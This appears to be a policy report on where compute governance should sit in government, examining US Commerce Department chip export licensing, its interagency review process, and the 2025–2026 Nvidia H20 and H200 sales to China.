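# Where compute governance should sit inside government

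## Chip controls, compute oversight and the question of which ministry runs them

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by controlling AI chips and computing power, or by using information about them. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, specialised processors such as those that the American company Nvidia sells to data centres. Governments' two main instruments are export restrictions on advanced chips and, in some countries, requirements that developers report their largest training runs (the computations that produce models). In many countries, the ministry responsible for chip controls also promotes trade or industry. In the United States, the Department of Commerce runs the controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

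It is hard to tell whether that placement weakens the controls as tools for AI safety, because a trade ministry's weak decisions may have causes that would also affect any other ministry given the job.

### Why chips give governments a handle on AI

Chips are easier to control than datasets, algorithms or trained models, which anyone who has downloaded them can easily pass on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can cut a user off, and a chip busy with one customer's computation cannot serve another. Their number and speed are easy to measure. Finally, very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about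 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, while Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics processors.

Those market shares are several years old, but ownership of the finished chips has since become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI put the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

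Chips can be counted, but Epoch AI still has to estimate who owns them from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures, and it does not explicitly model the chips smuggled into China. Sastry and colleagues propose, among other mechanisms, an international chip registry, which would replace such estimates with records. They also concede that controlling hardware is an imprecise way to govern AI, because some narrow but dangerous models need little compute and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for any given capability.

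### What a licence and a blacklist do

An export control is a legal rule that some goods, software or technology may leave a country only with government permission. The controls that matter here cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A requirement to get permission for a particular export, called a licence, makes the sale unlawful until the government agrees, but does not ban it outright. How much the requirement restricts exports depends on how officials treat the applications.

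The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change exporters' chances of getting a licence without changing the legal requirement to have one, as it did in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200 going to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS moved from a presumption of denial, under which applicants should expect to be refused, to case-by-case review. Applicants must certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient and that they have know-your-customer safeguards, meaning checks on who the buyer is.

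A licence requirement can also depend on the customer rather than the destination. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going.

The Entity List is a blacklist of foreign organisations. Controlled exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Officials use the list against a particular firm in a country that otherwise receives chips fairly freely, such as an intermediary they suspect of diversion (moving a controlled item to an unauthorised buyer or country).

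### Two purposes that share the same tools

Most of the politics of chip controls concerns a rival state. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quoted its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the step because America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave the same rationale in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), arguing that frontier AI will confer strategic, military and intelligence advantages that the United States should not surrender. On this view, the controls work if Chinese developers have less compute than they would otherwise have, regardless of what American developers do with theirs.

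AI safety requires a different approach, because a dangerous system could come from any developer, including a domestic one. To use compute controls for safety, a government would need to know who holds large stocks of chips and which cloud customers rent large amounts of computing power. It would also need to be able to check that other states keep their agreements and to stop a dangerous training run.

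Existing chip controls are designed to serve the first purpose and serve the second mostly by accident. For example, licence applications give BIS information about chips that leave the country but not about those that stay, even though American firms own most of the world's supply.

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls on cloud customers by covering remote access, the use of chips in a data centre abroad over a network. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence when they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing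 performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips. This is a real check on customers, with a fairly low threshold, but it depends on the customer's nationality, so a reckless training run by a British or American customer in the same building would not trigger it.

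*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: confirming how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries and keeping restricted parties out of the cloud. The devices that a treaty would most need, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature. By one estimate that Ansari cites, they need 18 months to four years of development and then four more years to spread widely enough. Reporting rules do not provide verification either, because developers supplied their own figures under the EU's duties for models above 10^25 operations, the US reporting order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and Britain's voluntary scheme.

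Refusing an export licence can help prevent a training run by keeping chips from accumulating in the wrong place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) treats this as the particular strength of export controls, since they act at the border, before anyone has built the cluster. Export controls do not affect chips already in place.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing framework, was the closest US chip controls have come to a safety instrument. It let companies and countries obtain large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also controlled some model weights, the files that make up a trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of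 it in November 2026.

The record of controls on China matters to AI safety partly because safety proposals build on the same machinery. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield treats the chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime and proposes an agreement under which states could buy large amounts of advanced compute once inspectors had found their practices safe. Somebody would have to grant or refuse those sales. The inference is loose, but a ministry that cannot maintain limits on sales to a declared adversary also seems unlikely to maintain limits on its own country's developers, where the commercial pressure is closer to home and there is no foreign enemy to rally support.

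### How the choice of ministry could matter

One route is conflicting goals. Any export control system has some tension built in. GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, describes the American system as managing security risks "while also facilitating legitimate trade". A dual mandate goes further, because it gives one organisation the duty both to promote an industry and to restrain it. When announcing the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) committed the country both to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from misuse. Nazak Nikakhtar, whom GZERO Media (2024) interviewed, has held both responsibilities herself. She was an assistant secretary in Commerce's International Trade Administration between 2018 and 2021, and also oversaw export controls while performing the duties of the head of BIS.

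Officials also depend on chipmakers to tell them what a chip can do, who bought it and which chips a threshold would affect. When Commerce investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, it asked Nvidia for the sales records. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies consider commenting on the 12-million threshold, which is a normal part of rule-making. Much of this dependence would remain if a defence ministry took over, because it would have to ask Nvidia too. But a trade ministry also deals with these firms daily as clients whose sales it exists to increase.

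When a decision needs one department's signature, that department's minister can also delay it without refusing it. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen". *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the decision belongs to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had already been criticised for not listing about 100 other companies. Lutnick has agreed to answer senators' questions in public on 17 December (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

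The opposing view is that a trade ministry knows the industry, so it can write controls that companies can follow and that cover the chips that matter. It also has a reason to keep controls proportionate, whereas a security ministry that bears none of the cost of lost sales may restrict too much.

### What would count as weakening, and what else could explain it

"Weakened" needs a meaning that an outsider can check. Four signs will serve.

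- Commerce, or its counterpart abroad, grants licences over the objections of security agencies. The objectors may be wrong in a given case, so a pattern tells more than a single sale.
- Rules arrive late or never. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule it promised a new regime, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* later reported the withdrawal of the department's most recent attempt at one.
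- Enforcement is thin: few inspections, small penalties, slow blacklisting. Senator Maria Cantwell made this charge in a letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) summarises, though an opposition senator's accusation is not a measurement.
- The government trades controls for commercial gains. The Wire China described export controls under the second Trump administration as bargaining chips in trade talks. And as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes, the White House announced a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance class the day before the January 2026 easing took effect.

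None of these signs alone shows that the ministry is at fault, because the head of government may have wanted the outcome. Asked about Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A defence secretary serving the same president might have held back too. BIS issued the remote-access rule, but its announcement described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Commerce does issue rules when the White House wants it to. However, several of Trump's departments wanted Megaspeed on the list and for months did not get their way, which is hard to attribute to the president alone unless he had quietly sided with Lutnick.

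Lack of capacity is another possible explanation. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes BIS as a 500-person agency that had lost a series of longtime officials and slowed its output of new regulations. In March 2025 the White House budget office blocked about $20 million of its funds, which one senator put at more than a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). A staff shortage slows approvals as well as restrictions, whereas a bias towards sales should slow only restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) found that licensing delays and staff losses were getting in the way of exports the president was eager to increase, which suggests a lack of capacity.

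The last rival explanation for inaction is that the law gives no ministry the power to act. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and introduced a bill to extend them. BIS then addressed much of the problem without the bill, by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve the restricted companies. The legal gap was evidently narrower than Lawler's account implied, and it can explain inaction only on activities that the law did not cover.

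To test whether placement mattered in any given case, we can imagine the same decision falling to a department with the same president, staff and statute but no duty to promote trade. If that department would still have granted the licence or left the rule unissued, the placement did not matter.

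## How the US Commerce Department decides a chip export licence

Until 1987, the Commerce officials who licensed sensitive exports worked in the department's International Trade Administration, which helps American firms sell abroad. Commerce then moved them into a separate bureau, which it renamed BIS in 2002. The move put some distance between the licensing staff and the sales staff, but both still answered to the Secretary of Commerce. BIS also kept a little sales work, since its stated duties included "defense trade advocacy", which means helping American arms makers win foreign orders.

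### Commercial aims in the law itself

Congress set the current legal basis for the controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (United States Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019). The Act allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary to further foreign policy or to restrict the export of items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. It also states that national security depends on American leadership in science and manufacturing, which requires American firms to be competitive in world markets. Officials must keep evaluating how the controls affect that leadership.

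Part of what critics call Commerce's commercial bias comes from the Act, so a Secretary of Defense who took over the controls would also have to weigh lost sales. The Act gives the president the power to control exports. The Secretary of Commerce exercises it on the president's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

AI safety fits awkwardly into the Act's list of purposes, which includes countering weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programmes that pose a threat, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. An accident during a training run at a friendly company falls under none of these. But the list also includes carrying out American foreign policy, which a president could interpret very broadly.

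### One application, from filing to the President

If an American server maker needs a licence to ship Nvidia chips to a cloud company in another country, its application follows a timetable that President Clinton set by executive order in *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The timetable is now in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*.

The company files electronically, and the review period starts when BIS registers the application. Within nine days, a licensing officer checks that the company has classified the chips correctly, asks for any missing documents, and either resolves the application or sends it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy at the same time. Each department may review any application, but can waive review of the types that do not concern it. Each then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that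 recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline or leaves out its reasons, BIS treats it as having no objection.

If the reviewing departments agree, the case can end there. If they disagree, it goes to the Operating Committee, where Commerce, Defense, State and Energy each have a seat. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair, a career BIS official, who hears the members' advice and decides alone. The exceptions are cases involving satellites, the hot sections of jet engines, and technologies the government has designated as emerging or foundational, on which the committee may vote.

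A department that disagrees with the chair's decision has five days to appeal. The appeal must be made in writing by a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. The departments vote at the appeal level and above.

| Stage | Chair | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | None | BIS staff | 9 | 9 |
| Review by other departments | None | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
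| Operating Committee | BIS official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | The chair, with few exceptions | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration | Majority of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Secretary of Commerce | Majority of the four secretaries | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
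| President | None | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

Representatives of the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and of the intelligence agencies may attend the three committees but do not vote.

The allowances add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. The process can take much longer in practice, because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, has officials check on a foreign buyer or seeks assurances from another government. Missing the limit also has few consequences. Clinton's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and the 2018 Act exempts licensing from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. A company can complain to Congress if its application is overdue.

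Commerce therefore has the most control in the middle of this process. Defense, State and Energy can outvote it three to one on appeal, but only if a senior official from one of them appeals within five days. If the Advisory Committee ties two to two, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands.

### How often Commerce overrules the others

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published the Operating Committee's record for fiscal years 2017 to 2019 in the January 2024 version of a review first released by the House committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul. Over those three years, the departments sent 1,042 disputed applications to the Operating Committee, and 412 of them ended without consensus. Its chair approved 255 of those and refused 141. In 60 cases the chair went against the majority of departments. The losing side took 61 cases to the next level.

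McCaul's staff read these numbers as a sign that Commerce may be abusing its position as both chair and member. They may be right, but the figures do not show in which direction the chair overruled the majority. In some of the 60 cases, the chair could have refused a licence that the other departments would have granted. Requiring the chair to follow the majority would also have changed only about 20 decisions a year, out of the tens of thousands of applications that BIS handles annually.

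Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, defends the arrangement in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Kim compares the chair to a neutral judge who applies written policy to agreed facts, and argues that a department that dislikes the outcome should get the regulation changed. By Kim's account, the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts or the rules did not support it. Kim made these decisions and so has an interest in defending them, but also knows the cases first-hand.

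The departments do not always take the positions critics expect. In one case that McCaul's staff describe, a company was on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense both wanted to let it receive a controlled technology because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State had concerns, but the licence was granted.

Some of the disputes may not reflect real disagreement. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO for *Export Controls* (2025) that they sometimes recommend refusal just to trigger the dispute process, because BIS then shares everything it has on the buyer. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified site that few people at Defense and Energy can open, and Energy's officials do not always know that such a report exists.

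That finding is more worrying than the vote counts. A department that cannot see the file on a chip buyer has little basis for objecting, and its silence counts as consent. Defense also told GAO about seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged doing this for five of them and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant to the export. They may have been, but Defense discovered the changes only by chance, while looking up precedents for new applications. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to give the other departments access to the information and to consult them before changing conditions.

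BIS has the most freedom earlier, when it decides whether an item needs a licence. The law requires it to consult the other departments on classifying items that all of them consider significant enough, but McCaul's staff found no procedure for settling disagreements. Officials they interviewed said BIS routinely ignored the advice it received.

### Approval rates and what they leave out

In fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days each and approved 85% of them, according to annual-report figures reported by Transport Topics. The high approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the controls are.

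Suppose exporters want to make 100 sales of a controlled chip. For 60 of them, the firms never apply for a licence because their lawyers expect a refusal or the customer will not wait. BIS approves 34 of the 40 applications it receives, so its approval rate is 85%, but only 34% of the sales exporters wanted go ahead. If BIS then signals that it will be more generous, firms apply for the other 60 sales as well, and BIS approves 20 of them. The approval rate falls to 54%, even though the number of sales going ahead rises by more than half, from 34 to 54.

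The rate also leaves out exports that need no licence. McCaul's staff found that in 2020 nearly 98% of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List, the main list of controlled goods, were shipped without a licence. Even if BIS approved none of the remaining 2%, most of the trade would continue.

Even so, the review reports that BIS approved nearly 90% of applications to export listed items to China in 2021. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to the telecoms company Huawei and $40 billion for sales to the chipmaker SMIC, both of which were on the Entity List. Actual licensed exports from the United States to China were much lower, at $1.5 billion in 2021, according to the same review. A licence permits sales up to some amount, and firms may use little of it. Many of the Huawei licences also covered goods that other countries made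 with American tools, as Kim explains, and these would not show up in US export statistics.

The review blamed the department's culture. Its most quoted charge, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), is that BIS too often makes "business and commerce the priority over national security". Many current and former officers told McCaul's staff that BIS struggles with its security mission because it sits in a department designed to increase exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, who had run the bureau, agreed that it saw itself more as an export-promotion agency than as a security regulator. These insiders' accounts deserve some weight, although most of the insiders are anonymous and a committee majority with a case to make chose which of their comments to use.

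The culture theory does not easily explain how quickly the approval rate fell. By fiscal 2022 the government was approving 69.9% of applications involving China and refusing or returning the rest. It took about 77 days to process them, compared with 40 for applications generally, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, reported by Shepardson for Reuters. This approval rate and the earlier one cover slightly different sets of applications, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the same bureau became noticeably stricter once the White House wanted it to. The rules had changed as well. Much of the earlier leniency came from regulations, written by Commerce itself, that required officers to favour approval for Chinese buyers who claimed to be civilian.

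Newer data are less detailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, with an average of 62 days. Its main text gives no overall approval rate, so the 85% for fiscal 2023 seems to be the latest official one. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking for the missing 2024 report. Congress passed a law in August 2025 requiring yearly reports to its committees on licences for blacklisted firms (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

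### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 total of 30,500 applications is about 20% lower than in fiscal 2023. A Bloomberg story reprinted by Transport Topics cited two people familiar with the data who put the fall at about 25% in a single year. That would put 2024 at roughly 40,700, which outsiders cannot check without the missing report. A third person, speaking from the bureau's side, told Bloomberg that companies had filed 15% fewer applications in 2025. If both figures are right, lower demand accounts for a little over half of the fall. This would be a weak defence of the bureau if exporters stopped applying because they had heard how long it took.

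Almost all of the increase in average waiting times between 2023 and 2025 came before the present leadership arrived. The average rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, but BIS reports that it was already 60 days in 2024, under President Biden. The critics' favourite comparison is misleading because it leaves out the 2024 figure. Warren makes this comparison, as does Zheng (2026) in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey by the US-China Business Council.

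However, the average makes BIS look faster because it covers only the applications that officials have finished with, so one that sits untouched for 18 months isn't counted. Two thirds of the companies in Zheng's survey had applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31% had some that had waited one to two years. Only 31 companies answered, all with an interest in faster approvals, and firms with stuck applications were probably keener to reply. Those percentages may therefore be too high, but the long waits themselves are hard to dismiss.

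Licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. The person from the bureau's side replied that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist, which would mean these sales were not routine.

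BIS was short of people well before 2025. GAO found that the Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licences and writes rules, had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. In the first ten of those years, applications rose 53%, from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 per position to 174. The bureau's budget roughly doubled, but most of the new posts went to an office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains. BIS last drew up a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and seems to have stopped using it after a year.

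By Bloomberg's count, nearly a fifth of those 218 people had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025. The remaining staff also took on new tariff investigations, which examine whether imports of steel, cars or chips threaten national security. BIS says in its annual report that it has opened more of these than under any earlier administration. This work to protect domestic industry used staff the bureau needed for export controls.

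### Leniency, incapacity or control from above

BIS does not appear to be controlled by exporters, who would want it to keep routine licences moving and stay in close touch with them. It has reportedly cut most of its meetings with the industry's technical advisory committees, and half of the companies that answered Zheng's question on procedure named this as a problem. It has also become stricter with blacklisted firms. The bureau reports that it granted them only 16 new licences in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under Biden, or almost 400 every nine months if spread evenly over four years.

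A lack of staff explains more, especially the slower processing already seen in 2024. It does not explain why licensing officers received instructions in early 2025 to suspend all processing, a pause still in effect that March, according to a person familiar with the matter and a document that Bloomberg saw. It also does not explain how closely the bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly controls individual licences. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, with a computer system built for the purpose, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word. Earlier heads of BIS rarely looked at single applications. When chip companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call and have the licence approved, which suggests that a shortage of officers was not what held those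 licences up.

Commerce declined to comment on Bloomberg's story. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, defended a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. The person from the bureau's side called the account of Lutnick's role false and blamed the 43-day government shutdown of late 2025 and the fall in applications. This person conceded that the administration had taken more control of the agency's work, but denied that it had caused a backlog. BIS says in its annual report that it handled licences "expeditiously", since 62 days is under the 90-day limit, although Congress asked in the 2018 Act for most decisions within 30 days.

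Control from above seems the best explanation of what happened in 2025 and 2026, though thin staffing made matters worse. It also explains, better than the other two do, why licensing was strict and generous at the same time. Exporters with political attention behind them did well while ordinary applications waited. BIS helped negotiate agreements to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the H20 and H200 sales to China became a matter for the president. Warren complains in her letter that BIS later gave the Emirati AI company G42 access to advanced chips without a licence.

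The charge of leniency is more plausible for the years before 2025. The department's position did matter somewhat then, mainly through decisions about what needed a licence, but also through the chair's tie-breaking power and the control of information. It is hard to say how much it mattered, because the law and successive White Houses also pushed towards leniency.

Placement also affects the delays. The appeals let Defense, State and Energy contest a decision that Commerce has made, but they don't let anyone force Commerce to make one. If all four departments agree on an application and the under secretary then doesn't act on it, there is no disagreement to escalate. Warren asked Lutnick and Kessler whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices*, the assistant secretary's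 post that carries the chair of the Advisory Committee is filled only temporarily. A bipartisan bill announced by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, which its own regulations have required since 1996. Any department that held the licensing power under these rules could delay in the same way, and a security ministry that disliked exports might do so more often.

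## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chip sales to China as part of trade policy, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy American rules. By January 2026 the government was ready to license the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast, in return for a 25% charge. President Trump made the main decisions, while the Commerce Department wrote the rules and handled the licences.

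### From a ban on the H20 to a charge on the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a processing speed below the limits BIS had set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, because China might use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

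The chip and its security risk were the same in August as in April. A government can reasonably accept such a risk to get something it needs more, and American manufacturers needed the magnets. But the 15% payment did not reduce the risk, and its legal basis was weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

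On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% payment. The H200 dates from 2023 and is one generation older than Blackwell, Nvidia's main line of chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

The government collects the 25% as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January 2026 rule eases licensing only for chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia must import them first. A presidential proclamation of 14 January puts a 25% tariff on them. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the tariff covers only two narrow ranges of chip performance and exempts nearly all domestic uses, so in practice it seems to fall on chips bound for China. The proclamation rules out refunds when the chips are re-exported. Pillsbury suggests that importers may still be able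 to avoid the duty with a temporary import bond, which allows duty-free entry for testing.

An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer still faces a presumption of denial, but the same chip gets case-by-case review if it goes through the United States. The detour has some security value because a laboratory must test samples there. But a trusted laboratory in Taiwan could run the same tests, so the detour mainly adds a tariff.

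### What the January 2026 rule requires

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, as does the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD. According to Baker McKenzie, an application gets case-by-case review only if it meets these conditions:

- The exporter certifies that the chips are below the performance limits and states how many it has shipped within the United States.
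- Sales to China will not delay American customers' orders for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from them.
- The combined processing performance of the chips going to China and Macau is at most half of what the exporter has shipped of the same product to American users.
- No military, military-intelligence or blacklisted user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
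- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.
- The exporter lists remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- An independent laboratory with American headquarters has tested the chips.

The conditions on orders, factory capacity and volume mostly protect American chip buyers. Those on remote users and model weights come closest to what an AI safety regulator would want, since BIS learns from them who is using a large cluster. But none of the conditions covers what the buyer trains, so a Chinese developer that is not on a blacklist could use the chips for a training run of any size.

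According to Pillsbury, Representative John Moolenaar warned Commerce in January 2026 that a worldwide memory shortage could make the rule's requirements hard to meet. That does not seem to have delayed many licences.

### What BIS approved and what China let in

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to licence records that Representative Brian Mast released on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) summarises the records. BIS granted the approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so if most of the approved chips were H200s, they would add up to about 4% of the world's AI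 compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. However, the department added some of these buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, and being on the list does not by itself bar a company from receiving chips.

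Far fewer chips reached mainland China, because Beijing restricted imports. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. China allowed the first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong.

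Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason. The $2.4 billion cannot include the whole Hong Kong stock, since the price would then be at most $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Presumably most of those chips were still unsold, or Nvidia had counted them in another quarter. The Hong Kong stock matters because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Beijing, rather than BIS, seems to be keeping the chips off the mainland.

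### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when Trump agreed to the H200 sales, has argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. He told a podcaster in April that doing so would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing its own and keeps it dependent on the United States. The idea is that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and that money spent on Nvidia does not go to Huawei. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

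Critics mainly reply that China would get the compute immediately, while the United States would benefit from China's dependence later, if at all. China can train its best models on Nvidia chips while subsidising Huawei. Dependence also gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and cutting it off became harder once chip sales were part of a trade truce.

Events in 2026 mostly support the critics. Beijing held back imports because it wanted to rely less on American technology, so Chinese officials apparently took Huang's argument seriously and acted to keep it from coming true. James reports that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market. Nvidia's defenders could answer that the offer came too late, because Beijing had already learned from three years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that answer is hard to refute.

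China's dependence on foreign chips could also be useful for AI safety, because an international agreement that limited large training runs by controlling the supply of chips would work better with it. The January rule does not use the leverage for this purpose, since it places no limits on training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and a press release

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the first tier was exempt from licensing, and BIS would presumptively approve applications for the second and refuse those for the third, which included China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that governments could double their cap on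 advanced chips, to as many as 100,000, if they aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security with America's.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

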